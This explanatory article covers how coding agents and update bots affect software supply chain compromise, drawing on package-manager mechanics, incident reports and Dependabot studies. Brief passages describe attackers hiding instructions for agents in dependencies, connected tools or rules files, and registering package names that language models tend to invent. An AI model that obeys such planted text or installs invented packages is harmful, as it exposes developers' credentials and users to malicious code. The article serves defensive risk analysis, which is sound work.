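# Autonomous coding agents and software supply chain compromise

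## How software is assembled from packages and kept up to date

A software supply chain is everything outside a program's own code that the program depends on before it reaches its users: the packages its developers reuse, the people who write those packages, and the services that store, build and deliver them. Russ Cox's *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* compares the chain to a fractal, "complex no matter how closely you look at it". Most of the material in it is published by people the program's developers don't know. In a supply chain compromise, an attacker gets harmful code into one part of the chain, and the projects that depend on that part install the code along with everything else.

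Developers have long used rule-based programs called update bots to keep their packages current. Coding agents now do part of this work. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can edit files, run commands and propose changes to a project. People who work on software security disagree about whether agents make compromises more likely and more damaging, or lower the total risk by repairing old flaws faster. Both arguments depend on how a package gets into a project.

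### From manifest to installed code

A developer is building a small JavaScript website for a café that shows the opening hours in each visitor's time zone. Instead of writing the date code, the developer uses an existing package, `date-labels` (the package names in this example are invented). The package is hosted on a registry, a public service where anyone can download packages and anyone with an account can publish them. The main JavaScript registry is npm, which is also the name of the command-line program that fetches packages from it. The Python equivalent is PyPI. A new version usually becomes available worldwide within seconds, and no outside reviewer has to approve it first.

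The developer types `npm install date-labels`. The command names no version, so npm normally fetches the release tagged "latest", according to npm's documentation. It then adds a line to the manifest, the file that lists the dependencies the developer wants. A dependency is any package that the project uses. In JavaScript the manifest is `package.json`, and the new line reads `"date-labels": "^1.4.0"`.

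That line pairs a name with a version range. Version numbers have three parts, and *Versions of dependencies*, from the rival package manager Yarn, explains the convention for them. Package authors raise the first number for changes that break existing uses, the second for new features that don't break them, and the third for bug fixes. The symbol before the version number determines how far npm may move from that version.

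| Entry in the manifest | Stable versions that npm may install |
|---|---|
| `1.4.0` | 1.4.0 only |
| `~1.4.0` | 1.4.0 and later bug fixes, such as 1.4.7, but not 1.5.0 |
| `^1.4.0` | 1.4.0 and anything later below 2.0.0 |
| `*` | any version |

npm adds a caret to version numbers by default, so an ordinary dependency entry allows releases that don't exist yet. Version numbering is also only a convention, so whoever controls a package can label any change a bug fix.

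`date-labels` has its own manifest, which lists `zone-table` at `^2.1.0`. npm picks a release in that range, normally the newest (say 2.3.0), then reads `zone-table`'s manifest and continues until nothing remains to fetch. `zone-table` is a transitive dependency, one that another dependency brings in. The café's developer never chose it and may never have heard of it. Package managers commonly fetch dozens or hundreds of packages for a project this way (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022, *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains*). Where two packages need incompatible versions of a third, npm installs both versions, so a project can still run a flawed copy after its developer has fixed the other.

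npm then writes a second file, the lockfile, which records the exact versions it installed. npm's *package-lock.json* lists what the file holds for each package: the version, the address it came from, a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of the downloaded file) and a flag for packages that run code during installation. The developer stores the lockfile with the source code. A colleague who installs the project a month later gets `zone-table` 2.3.0 again, even if 2.3.1 has come out. A matching hash proves that the file has not changed since the first installation. It is no evidence that the file was harmless to begin with, a limit that Cox also notes in the checksum database of the Go programming language, whose development he led.

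npm uses only the project's own lockfile and ignores any `package-lock.json` it finds elsewhere, so the version of `zone-table` that the maintainers of `date-labels` tested does not affect which version the café's site gets. Without its own lockfile, the site could get a new version of `zone-table` on any fresh installation, even if neither the site nor `date-labels` had changed. npm gives this as the reason for having lockfiles.

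The two files can stop matching, for instance after someone edits the manifest by hand. `npm install` then looks for versions that satisfy the manifest and rewrites the lockfile. A stricter command, `npm ci`, stops with an error and changes neither file. npm recommends it for automated environments. The main one is the build pipeline, a set of automated jobs that test, build and publish a project, often with access to its credentials. A pipeline may install the whole dependency tree many times a day with nobody watching.

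Some packages come with an install script, which is code that runs on the user's machine during installation. Legitimate uses include compiling a component for the machine's processor. The script runs with the rights of whoever started the installation, so it can read any files and access keys that person or pipeline can read. Earlier versions of npm ran these scripts automatically, including those of transitive dependencies. GitHub, which owns npm, reports in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) that npm 12 reversed this default in July 2026, so a dependency's script now runs only if the project explicitly allows it. The change does not stop malicious code in the ordinary part of a package, which can run later when the website or its tests load it.

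Keeping the site current therefore means changing the lockfile on purpose. Raising the range in the manifest may not be enough, because npm keeps the installed version as long as it satisfies the new range. The developer has to make npm resolve the ranges again. npm will then find a fix for `zone-table`, a transitive dependency, if it is released as 2.3.1, but not if it exists only in 3.0.0, which the range in `date-labels` excludes. In that case, the café must either wait for the maintainers of `date-labels` to allow the newer version or force it with an override, an entry described in npm's *package.json* documentation, which could break something.

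### Old versions and new releases

Suppose `zone-table` 2.3.0 has an accidental bug that lets a visitor crash the site. Somebody finds it, the maintainers fix it in 2.3.1, and a public advisory describes the flaw. Version 2.3.0 is now a known-vulnerable version, meaning one with a publicly disclosed security flaw that nobody planted. Attackers can read about the flaw in the advisory, and the site remains exposed until it stops using 2.3.0.

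Suppose that a thief gets into the account of the `zone-table` maintainer and publishes 2.3.2, which copies access keys from every machine that installs it. This is a malicious release, a version published to do harm. It is most dangerous while it is new and nobody has inspected it. Once someone reports it, the registry removes it, and new installations stop. The time between publication and removal is the exposure window. A project that stays on 2.3.0 throughout that window avoids the attack, although it still has the old flaw.

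Cox calls attacks and vulnerabilities "distinct problems with distinct potential solutions". They are hard to separate in daily practice, because the range `^2.1.0` allows both 2.3.1 and 2.3.2, and the same command fetches either. However, to exploit the accidental flaw, an attacker has to find the café's site and reach the faulty code, which many projects never call. The malicious release needs no such second step and often harms the developer's own computer first.

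Frequent updates bring repairs sooner but also make a project more likely to install a malicious release. Consider a hypothetical 10,000 projects that each resolve their dependencies afresh every *T* hours, at evenly spread times. If a malicious release stays public for *w* hours, and *w* is less than *T*, then a share *w*/*T* of the projects installs it. A repair for a known flaw reaches the average project after *T*/2 hours. If the malicious release is public for six hours and projects update monthly, about 83 of them install it, and the average wait for a repair is 15 days. With daily updates, 2,500 projects install it, and the average wait is 12 hours. A cooldown, a rule that a new release must have been public for a set time before anyone installs it, is meant to reduce this trade-off.

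"Old" and "new" are shorthand. A new release can contain accidental flaws that nobody has found yet, and an undetected malicious release can remain in thousands of lockfiles long after it is published.

### Ways into a package

Ladisa and colleagues arrange attacks by how far they interfere with existing packages. An attacker can create a new package, imitate the name of a real one, or subvert a real one through its source code, its build or its distribution. Four routes matter most for dependency updates:

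- Stolen publishing account: an attacker obtains a maintainer's password or access token and publishes a new version under that maintainer's name.
- Maintainer takeover: an attacker gains control of a project by winning the maintainer's trust, often through months of useful contributions, or by taking over the maintainer's role.
- Look-alike or newly invented package: an attacker registers a name that resembles a popular package, or one that language models tend to make up, and waits for installations.
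- Compromised build pipeline: an attacker tampers with the automated jobs that turn source code into a package, so that the package contains code which its authors never wrote.

Exploiting made-up package names is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. npm's *Threats and Mitigations* describes account takeover through compromised passwords as the most common attack.

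These routes reach the café's website in different ways. A stolen account, a maintainer takeover and a compromised pipeline all produce a new version of a package that the project already uses, so the project's existing version range can allow it. A look-alike package gets in only if a person or program adds its name to a manifest. Provenance, a signed record of the source code and build job that produced a package, helps establish where a file came from, but not whether the code is harmless.

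An attacker can also use one malicious package to compromise others. In the taxonomy of Ladisa and colleagues, the branch for compromising a maintainer's computer loops back to the root of the tree, because a malicious package can be used to compromise that computer. If the café's developer also publishes packages, the keys that `zone-table` 2.3.2 copies may be enough for an attacker to publish malicious versions of those packages.

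### Update bots and coding agents

An update bot, such as Dependabot or Renovate, checks the registry on a schedule for newer versions of a project's dependencies. When it finds one that its configuration permits, it opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that a maintainer can review, merge or refuse. For the café, it might propose moving `date-labels` from 1.4.0 to 1.5.0, but it would not decide that the site needs a calendar as well. Its rules are written down, so someone who reads them can largely predict what it will propose.

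A new package version can run before anyone reviews it, even when a bot proposes the update in a pull request. Opening the pull request commonly starts the build pipeline, which installs the new version to test it. Some teams also let the bot's changes merge automatically when the tests pass.

A coding agent starts from a task in ordinary language, such as "let customers book a table". It plans, edits files, runs commands and reads the results until it judges the task complete. It also chooses packages. *Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates* (Singla, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as determining which dependencies to add, remove or update while they write the code. An agent can therefore add a new package name to a manifest, and an attack that uses a look-alike package depends on that step. The agent may also change the build pipeline. *Threat Landscape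 of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) lists both abilities among the risks of letting agents work with little human oversight.

Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, distinguish two ways an agent can declare a dependency. The same agent can use both, and the choice affects which of the two dangers it faces. The agent may write the manifest itself and supply a version number from its training data, which ends at some past date, so the number may belong to a release with flaws that have since become public. Or it may run a command such as `npm install date-labels`, which takes the latest release from the registry, even if that release is only ten minutes old.

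Bots and agents also handle dependencies at different times. A bot detects a dependency only after a developer has pushed it to the shared repository, as Sharma and colleagues point out, while an agent adds a dependency, installs it and runs code that uses it right away. By the time the agent's work reaches a pull request, any install script that npm permits has already run. What the script could steal depends on the setup. An agent in a sealed container may have nothing worth stealing within reach, but one working in a developer's terminal can often use that person's files, cloud keys and publishing tokens. Bots also need credentials to open pull requests, but their task requires a narrower set.

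The boundary between bots and agents is somewhat blurred. A team can schedule an agent only to raise version numbers, or have one review and merge what a bot proposes. The risk depends on which decisions the program makes and what it can access or change while making them.

### Reach, speed and privilege

Amplification here means an increase in how many projects a compromise reaches, how fast it reaches them, or how much it can do in them. Each is measured separately, and one can change without the others.

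Reach is the number of projects or machines that install a malicious release. Download counts are the easiest figure to find, but they measure reach poorly because one pipeline can download the same package hundreds of times, while a company's internal copy of the registry can serve a thousand developers after a single download. Lockfiles in public repositories give a better count of projects, though they exclude private code and installations not recorded in a lockfile.

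Speed is measured by the delay between a release's publication and its installation. Its effect on risk depends on the exposure window, the time a malicious release stays available. If the registry removes a malicious release after six hours, a program that cuts a project's usual delay from thirty days to ten makes almost no difference to that attack, but one that cuts it from a day to an hour could cause the project to install the release before it is removed.

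Privilege is what malicious code can do where it runs, including which files it can read, which credentials it finds, and whether those credentials let it change or publish other software. The same release may achieve nothing on a test machine without secrets, but on a machine with a token for publishing a popular package, it can start a second compromise that spreads to that package's users.

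## Three views of agents that update dependencies

Security researchers disagree about how much coding agents increase the reach, speed and privilege of a compromise, and whether that increase matters more than the old flaws agents could fix. Their arguments fall into three positions. The amplification view is that agents spread compromises further and faster and give malicious code more to steal. The faster-patching view is that agents lower the total risk, because only automation can keep up with the flaws projects already have. The pipeline view is that the weakness is in registries and build pipelines, whether a person, a bot or an agent does the updating. Few of the people cited here use these labels, and several hold parts of more than one position.

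### More installations and less suspicion

Gumbley and Ryan begin *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, an essay on the software author Martin Fowler's website, by noting that developers' computers attracted attackers long before anyone ran an agent on them. Developers need broad rights to do their work, and what they assemble goes into production systems, so malicious code that enters at this point can do wide damage. An assistant that only suggests code leaves the developer to run it, whereas an agent acts with the developer's rights. Trent (2026) concludes in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that teams should treat an agent as untrusted code that an adversary can steer.

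Agents also install a lot of software. Bloom Security, a company that blocks risky installations for its customers, studied agents at dozens of organisations. It reported that they install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on some developers' machines, not counting transitive dependencies (Adebayo, 2026). *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, the contributed article containing these figures, does not say how many packages people installed on the same machines before they had agents, so it is unclear how many of these installations are additional.

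The claim about suspicion rests mostly on expert judgement. Coker (2026) reports in *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* that Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, thinks AI assistants have sped up development and so probably reduced scrutiny of third-party packages. The group also believes that the rapid adoption of these tools contributed to several large compromises in 2025 and early 2026. Google has commercial reasons both to stress this risk and to play it down, because it sells threat intelligence and also offers a coding agent. Chris O'Ferrell, chief executive of the security company CodeHunter, told Enterprise Security Tech that the autonomy people give to agents often lets packages run before any human has inspected them.

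In the café example, a person adding a package might hesitate over an unfamiliar name or a project with a single release, but for an agent the package is one of many steps toward a working booking form. A developer can insist on approving each step, but Gumbley and Ryan warn of "approval fatigue", in which people faced with rapid machine output come to trust it without checking. They still list human review among their safeguards, so part of their remedy depends on attention that they expect to decline.

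Reach, speed and privilege also compound when malicious code spreads by itself. Suppose a malicious release steals publishing keys, and each package it takes over leads to three more. If a round of spreading takes three hours and the registry needs six hours to react, the attack completes two rounds, and the second adds nine packages. If agents install new releases so promptly that a round takes one hour, the attack completes six rounds, and the last adds 729. A real attack would run out of fresh targets and draw attention as it grew, but a modest gain in speed could still matter far more for a self-spreading release than for an isolated one.

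### Old code and a flood of new flaws

The advice to update quickly is older than coding agents. In *Secure at every step*, Kaczorowski (2020), then a GitHub product manager, wrote that developers should stay current so that they can apply urgent fixes. Vumetric's *What to do about open source vulnerabilities?* (2021) reports a similar argument from David A. Wheeler, then director of open-source supply chain security at the Linux Foundation, that automated testing and rapid deployment are critical. Wheeler cited a finding by the security company Synopsys that 84 percent of codebases contained at least one vulnerability.

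PentesterLab's *What Dependency Management Can Learn from Certificate Management?* explains why delay also makes the eventual update harder. When a project moves up one minor version at a time, each update brings a small set of changes, and the tests usually show what broke. If it skips several versions, it has to absorb all their changes together, perhaps on the day a serious flaw becomes public.

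AI has made this old argument more urgent by increasing the number of known flaws. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026), which offers advice from two open-source foundations to maintainers and security engineers, says that language models now find vulnerabilities and write patches faster than any human team can. Christopher Robinson, who co-wrote it, told Infosecurity Magazine that maintainers used to struggle with worthless AI-written reports but now face an influx of relevant ones. He dated the change to spring 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview.

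More known flaws are also becoming worth attacking as reliable attacks get cheaper to write. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, points out that many flaws used to go unexploited because writing such an attack took time and money.

Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has therefore told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across all their technology, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. The NCSC recommends updating by default, and automatically where possible, according to National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’*. Sharma and colleagues cite Wheeler's August 2026 essay, *Accelerate Deployment for the Vulnerability Tsunami*, for the argument that the volume of new vulnerabilities requires deploying updates faster.

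If the number of fixes grows and the number of developers doesn't, only automation can keep up. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends automated processes that continuously deliver updates and test each one for breakage. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it would gain from this advice. Sonatype, which sells dependency management, makes a similar case in *Automation You Can Trust*. It observes that developers put off upgrades even when a fix exists, because they fear the new version will break their code.

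That fear is the best reason for using an agent rather than an ordinary update bot. A bot can update the café's version of `date-labels`, but if the new version uses different function names, somebody has to rewrite the code that calls those functions. An agent can make those changes, run the tests and try again.

Sharma and colleagues, academic researchers, want to close the gap between an agent first using an old version and a bot updating it. A cooldown lengthens this gap. Their tool, YUL, checks each dependency declaration against the registry before the agent can save it. If a newer release exists, YUL blocks the change and gives the agent the version to use. This closes the gap for known flaws, but because YUL sets no minimum age for releases, it would also direct an agent to a malicious release that the registry still listed as the latest.

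Faster updating also helps less when a flaw is harmless or has no fix yet. Sonatype itself estimates that 75 percent of vulnerabilities are in transitive dependencies that the project's code never uses. Maintainers also have to produce a fix before anyone can install it. Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate that evaluating a single vulnerability report takes one to eight hours, and they note that better detection doesn't by itself improve security. They expect some companies that face legal deadlines to publish their own fixed copies of packages rather than wait. A project that automatically follows the original package would not receive those fixes.

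### Stolen tokens and over-privileged builds

Holders of the pipeline view would rather prevent a malicious release from being published than stop an agent from installing it. In November 2025 a blogger who writes as insanitybit reviewed nine well-known supply chain attacks and traced most of them to stolen credentials and to build tools or services with more access than they needed. In the compromise of the Python package Ultralytics, for example, code that ran during the build could both read credentials and use the network, and insanitybit asks why any build tool allows that combination. In the post, insanitybit argues against cooldowns and does not discuss agents, but the reasoning applies directly to them.

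The proposed fixes use familiar techniques. Registries could require maintainers to log in with credentials that a fake website can't capture, and warn users when a project's maintainers change. Package managers could confine build code so that it can't read arbitrary files or contact arbitrary servers. A new version would need permission for any additional access, as a browser extension does. A public log of signed releases would show where and when each release originated, which would expose an attacker who used stolen credentials to publish from elsewhere.

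Such repairs protect everyone who uses the registry. When npm 12 stopped running dependencies' install scripts by default, the café gained the same protection whether its developer, a bot or an agent ran the command. Making agents more cautious protects only the people who use those agents, and the agents' makers have to repeat the work for each new model.

Rule-based programs can also spread a compromise without a language model. The security scanner Trivy was compromised in March 2026. According to Varun Sharma, co-founder of the security company StepSecurity, Renovate and Dependabot then opened pull requests that moved projects to compromised revisions, and those pull requests were merged. His account appears in an article from ReversingLabs, which sells supply chain security software.

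Recent incidents show that registries and pipelines remain weak even after some of these repairs. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026), written for the security company BoostSecurity, examines more than 30 packages that were published under a Red Hat name and carried a credential-stealing worm. npm accepted them through trusted publishing, which relies on proof that an approved build job made the release. Their provenance was also valid and accurately recorded that the code came from a throwaway branch of the project, but nobody had checked which branch it was.

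Bloom found a different fault in the same system. Adebayo reports that npm identified trusted source repositories by name instead of by permanent identifier, which left more than 1,500 packages open to attack. GitHub fixed this in October 2026, almost four months after receiving the report. Both faults lay upstream of anyone who installed the packages, as the pipeline view predicts. But both were in a control that npm had added to make publishing safer, so it would be rash to assume that better controls will soon make everyone else's caution unnecessary.

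Hardening registries does little against a trusted insider. A hostile contributor to XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, spent years gaining trust before adding malicious code. insanitybit concedes that there is little to offer against such an attack beyond more tests and code review.

### How the views fit together

These arguments concern different parts of the same risk. The café's total expected harm can be written as a simplified sum, with one term for malicious releases and another for known flaws:

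harm per year ≈ *M* × *h* × (*w*/*T*) + *K* × *d* × (*T*/2)

As in the earlier example of 10,000 projects, the chance of installing a malicious release is *w*/*T* and the average wait for a repair is *T*/2, but *w* and *T* are now in days. *M* is the number of malicious releases a year among the café's dependencies, and *h* is the harm from installing one. *K* is the number of flaws newly disclosed each year in the versions the café uses, and *d* is the expected harm for each day that one stays unrepaired.

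The three views can all be true at once. On the amplification view, agents shorten *T* by installing updates sooner and raise *h* by holding more keys. On the faster-patching view, AI has raised *K* and *d* so much that the benefits of a shorter *T* outweigh its risks. On the pipeline view, lowering *M* is the most useful thing anyone can do.

The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at *T* = √(2*Mhw*/*Kd*). The best interval between updates would halve if registries prevented three out of four malicious releases, or if AI multiplied the number of known flaws by four. It would double if an agent's credentials made each malicious installation four times as harmful. Pipeline repairs and taking publishing keys away from agents therefore both make fast patching safer.

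The model treats all releases alike, although a project can install security fixes quickly and delay other releases. It also covers only scheduled updates. An agent that installs a calendar package mid-task exposes the café to a release that may be malicious, without fixing anything. Much of the amplification argument concerns such installations, while much of the faster-patching argument concerns deliberate upgrades, so the two arguments partly address different work.

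Many people combine the views. Thoughtworks published Gumbley and Ryan's warning in a series by its technologists. It has also recommended merging dependency updates automatically when a project has extensive tests and security scanning, but cautions that faster patching can't be the whole strategy. Aniszczyk and colleagues promote AI for repairs, but warn that models can make up package names and give outdated recommendations. They maintain that limiting privileges still works. According to Computer Weekly, Whitehouse advises larger organisations to seek assurance from their open-source supply chains as well as prepare to patch.

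Stronger registry controls may also push attackers toward agents. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Attackers Are Targeting AI Coding Tools* (2026) describes a ten-month review by Intel 471, which sells threat intelligence. Intel 471 expects these controls to make established attacks less reliable, and it found that attackers are already probing build processes and the configuration files of AI coding tools. If Intel 471 is right, the success of the pipeline view would make the amplification view more relevant.

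### The disputed questions

Security companies argue for all three views, often in ways that favour their own products. Some of the clearest arguments for faster patching, however, come from a government agency and academic researchers. Commercial interest is therefore a poor guide to which view is right. The disagreement depends on six questions that evidence can help answer.

- Does automation speed up the adoption of new releases? Holders of the amplification and faster-patching views both assume that it does. But a bot only proposes a change, and Thoughtworks notes that teams need discipline to deal with its pull requests promptly. If teams leave them unmerged, automation brings neither the extra exposure nor the repairs.

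- Do agents choose worse packages and versions than people? Models learn from old code and sometimes invent package names, but agents can look up the current release, and people also copy outdated instructions. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) found that agents select known-vulnerable versions somewhat more often than people do, while Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found that agents rarely add new dependencies at all.

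- Who installs malicious releases while they are available? If build pipelines that fetch new versions automatically account for most installations, agents add little to the reach of an attack. If agents account for many, the amplification view gains force. Individual anecdotes are weak evidence here. Bloom reported blocking an agent that tried to install a package affected by the npm flaw, but that package was open to attack, which does not mean that anyone had put malicious code in it.

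- Do agents open new ways in? Gumbley and Ryan argue that they do, because an agent may act on instructions hidden in a dependency, a connected tool or a rules file, whereas older build tools didn't interpret ordinary text. A holder of the pipeline view can reply that the damage still depends on what the agent can access, and that isolation and narrow permissions limit it as they would for any other program.

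- Does human review still catch hostile changes? Review is the last barrier in many of the proposed safeguards, and both machine-written code and vulnerability reports add to the reviewers' work. Yet the XZ attacker got past human trust without flooding anyone, and the Trivy case suggests that routine version changes may get little scrutiny even when a simple bot proposes them.

- Should projects wait before installing a new release, or hurry? William Woodruff, whose essay insanitybit was answering, favours waiting so that security companies can find malicious releases first. Sharma and colleagues count the same wait as extra time with known flaws. Aaron Linskens, in Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy*, accepts a short delay as a fallback but prefers to inspect each release, which Sonatype's own firewall product does. Vishal Agarwal, chief technology officer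 of Averlo, told ReversingLabs that patching fast and holding versions fixed are in "structural conflict". He would decide case by case, according to what each dependency can reach and what a compromise would cost.

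## Do update bots make projects adopt new releases sooner?

Update bots have proposed new versions for about a decade, and researchers have measured how projects respond. Projects with a bot tend to update sooner, but the gain depends on whether anyone merges the bot's proposals.

### From a new release to a merged change

Suppose the maintainers of `date-labels` publish version 1.5.0, and the café's site uses Dependabot, GitHub's update bot. Dependabot accounts for more than 65 percent of dependency-management activity on GitHub, according to a 2024 estimate cited in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026).

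Dependabot checks for new releases on a schedule, usually daily, weekly or monthly, so it does not detect 1.5.0 immediately. GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* describes a recent default under which it also waits until a release is at least three days old. It then opens a pull request, unless it has reached its limit on open ones, which is usually five. At that limit, it opens no more until someone merges or closes one, and GitHub's documentation explains that further proposals have to wait for a later scheduled run.

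A person gets one chance to review the update, usually after the build pipeline has already installed and tested 1.5.0. The pull request shows the version number change and some release notes, but not the new code inside the package. A developer who approves it has usually judged whether the update will break the site, not whether the package is malicious.

The schedule and the three-day minimum apply only to version updates, the routine proposals to move to a newer release. If a project has switched on security updates, Dependabot also proposes replacements for versions with known flaws. It opens these proposals as soon as someone discloses a flaw that has a fix, and they move the project to the nearest repaired version instead of the latest one.

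Security updates shorten the café's wait for repairs, while version updates, which are far more common, account for most of its contact with brand-new releases. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) examined 540,665 Dependabot pull requests and found that only 6.9 percent replaced a version that had a publicly known flaw. A count of merged bot updates is therefore a poor measure of how many known flaws a project has repaired, although some of the other updates may have removed flaws that nobody had disclosed yet.

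### How much sooner projects update

The earliest large study is from 2017 and examined Greenkeeper, a bot for npm projects that has since shut down. In *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?*, Mirhosseini and Parnin compared 2,578 projects that received the bot's pull requests with 1,273 that used no such tool. They also studied 3,619 projects that only displayed a badge that turned red when a dependency was out of date. Projects with the bot upgraded 1.6 times as often as those with no tool, and projects with the badge upgraded 1.4 times as often. The average lag between updates was 85 days with the bot and 114 days with no tool.

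Much of the increase in frequency may have come from reminding people, since a badge that changed nothing in the code produced most of it. However, the badge had almost no effect on the lag, which averaged 113 days. The bot's advantage also varied by package. For the database driver `mongodb`, projects with the bot had a longer average lag than those without a tool (145 days against 131). Projects were not assigned to the groups at random, and those with Greenkeeper had about twice as many stars on GitHub, so they may already have been better maintained.

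He and colleagues avoided part of this problem by following the same projects over time. They measured technical lag, the time between the release of the version in use and the release of the newest version, averaged over a project's direct dependencies. In 613 npm projects, mean lag fell from 49 days when the project adopted Dependabot to 25 days three months later, and the median fell from 14 days to just under 4. The share of projects with no lag rose from a quarter to more than a third over the same period.

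Mean lag had already fallen from 74 to 49 days in the three months before projects adopted the bot, so the researchers fitted a model that allowed for the existing trend. They estimated a drop of 31 days at adoption. This is good evidence that something changed then, but a team that installs a bot may also have decided that month to catch up on updates by hand.

Whether a project installs a malicious release depends on how quickly it adopts that particular release, which technical lag does not show. Merge times are a closer measure. In a study by He and colleagues, developers merged about 70 percent of routine Dependabot pull requests, half of them within roughly four hours. However, the study included only projects with at least ten merged Dependabot pull requests, which excludes teams that ignored the bot from the start.

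| Study and type of pull request | Share merged | Median time to merge | Mean time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirhosseini and Parnin: Greenkeeper updates | 32% | not given | not given |
| He and colleagues: Dependabot, routine | 70% | 4 hours | 1.8 days |
| He and colleagues: Dependabot, security, project also uses version updates | 74% | 4 hours | 3.5 days |
| He and colleagues: Dependabot, security, project does not use version updates | 76% | 18 hours | 8.2 days |

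These figures allow a rough estimate of exposure. If a malicious release stays public for six hours, and projects' bots check for updates once a day at evenly spread times with no minimum release age, the bots would open pull requests in a quarter of the projects. The pipelines there would normally install the release to test it. Even if developers instantly merged 70 percent of those pull requests, only 17.5 percent of the projects would adopt the release, and the real share would be well below that because half of all merges take more than four hours. In this example the bots expose more pipelines than finished products, but would expose neither if they waited until a release was three days old.

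### Why people leave updates unmerged

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2021 study that found developers merged 37 percent of bots' pull requests, compared with 73 percent of people's. But an unmerged pull request does not always mean the project kept the old version.

Alfadel, Costa and colleagues examined 13,003 completed security pull requests in JavaScript projects in *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests* (2021). Developers had merged 65 percent, with a median time of one day. The researchers read the rest to find out why they had not been merged. In 51 percent, a newer pull request had replaced the old one, and in 30 percent someone had already made the update by hand. Failed tests accounted for only 3.2 percent. The merge rate therefore understates how many projects eventually got the fix, though a project whose pull request keeps being replaced may still be waiting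 for it.

Urgency had little effect on how soon projects merged updates. Alfadel and colleagues found no significant association between a flaw's severity and whether a project merged the fix within four days. Projects that were active or had accepted many such updates before were quicker, while those with many dependencies were slower. In the survey by He and colleagues, 73 percent of developers agreed that they gave security updates higher priority, yet their projects took longer on average to merge security updates than routine ones. One explanation is that some developers consider a flaw irrelevant if it is in a tool they use only during development.

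Breakage is the more common worry with routine upgrades. Mirhosseini and Parnin found that 24 percent of builds failed when Greenkeeper changed a version, and that projects with the bot went back to an older version 35 percent more often than projects with no tool, typically after two or three days. Developers named breaking changes as a leading concern and worried least about checking for new versions, which is the part a bot does best.

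Bots also produce a lot of noise. *There's no Such Thing as a Free Lunch* (Rombaut, Cogo and colleagues, 2023) studied 93,196 issue reports that Greenkeeper opened when a new release fell within a project's accepted version range and the tests failed. These reports made up half of all issues in the projects that used the bot. One in five developer comments on them called the report a false alarm. Greenkeeper also tried returning to the earlier version automatically, but the tests still failed in more than two-thirds of attempts, often because the fault was in the project's own test setup.

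False alarms of this kind lead developers to distrust test failures. Passing tests are also weak evidence that a release is safe, because a malicious version of a date library, for example, can handle dates correctly while it copies keys. *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management* (2024) cites earlier research showing that projects commonly have poor tests for dependency updates, so tests can miss even accidental breakage.

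Many teams make their update bot check for new releases less often. A study by He and colleagues found that 56.2 percent of the check frequencies in Dependabot configurations were daily and only 7 percent were monthly, but when developers changed the frequency, they lowered it more often than they raised it. About 11 percent of the projects dropped Dependabot, and most of those moved to another bot, usually Renovate. *Dependency management bots in open-source systems* reports that 77 percent of projects tried more than one bot before settling or switching, and that noise was among the reasons developers discussed.

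GitHub now gives similar advice. *Tame Dependabot* uses the example of GCToolkit, a Microsoft library in which 92 of 578 commits were Dependabot version changes. The project moved from daily checks to one grouped pull request a month for each package system. Its old settings had never requested version updates for the Java packages the library itself uses, so Dependabot had been making many updates but leaving out the dependencies that mattered most. Grouping saves time, but one reviewer then has to judge perhaps ten packages at once, which could make a single odd release easier to miss.

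### Merging without a person

A study by He and colleagues found that third-party tools automatically merged 8.17 percent of Dependabot pull requests. That figure understates how little some developers look at updates. Most developers in the study's survey said they merged quickly if the update seemed safe, and one wrote that they "almost never have to look" because they had tests.

Researchers and GitHub have disagreed about whether Dependabot should merge its own pull requests. The early version could do so once the tests passed. Alfadel and colleagues found that this setting was strongly associated with fast security fixes, and they recommended it, particularly for projects short of maintainers. GitHub refused to include the feature in the later, built-in Dependabot, arguing that it would let malicious dependencies spread without maintainers' supervision, according to He and colleagues.

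Both positions are reasonable if they apply to different updates. GitHub's objection is strongest for version updates, which can bring in a release that nobody has examined. A security update usually moves to a version named in a public advisory, and GitHub sends alerts only for advisories it has reviewed, so an attacker would find it harder to get a new release adopted this way. A project can therefore get much of the benefit of automatic merging, with less risk, by limiting it to security updates. Published merge figures rarely show which kind of update a script was handling.

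### Agents that take over alerts and repairs

In April 2026 GitHub began letting developers assign a Dependabot alert, a notice that a project uses a flawed package, to a coding agent. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* (2026) names Copilot, Claude and Codex as options. The agent reads the advisory, checks how the project uses the package, opens a draft pull request and tries to fix any tests the update breaks. A team can assign one alert to several agents and compare their drafts. If a package contains malware and no clean new version exists, an agent can return the project to the last known safe version. Agents could therefore help projects recover sooner from a malicious release, though they could also install one sooner.

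A person with write access normally makes the assignment, but GitHub's *Dependabot alerts* documentation says programs can also manage assignments. In August 2026, GitHub let its Copilot reviewer examine bots' pull requests automatically and give those from Copilot's own coding agent a full review (GitHub, 2026). A project can now automate the alert, the repair and the first review, so people need only decide whether to merge.

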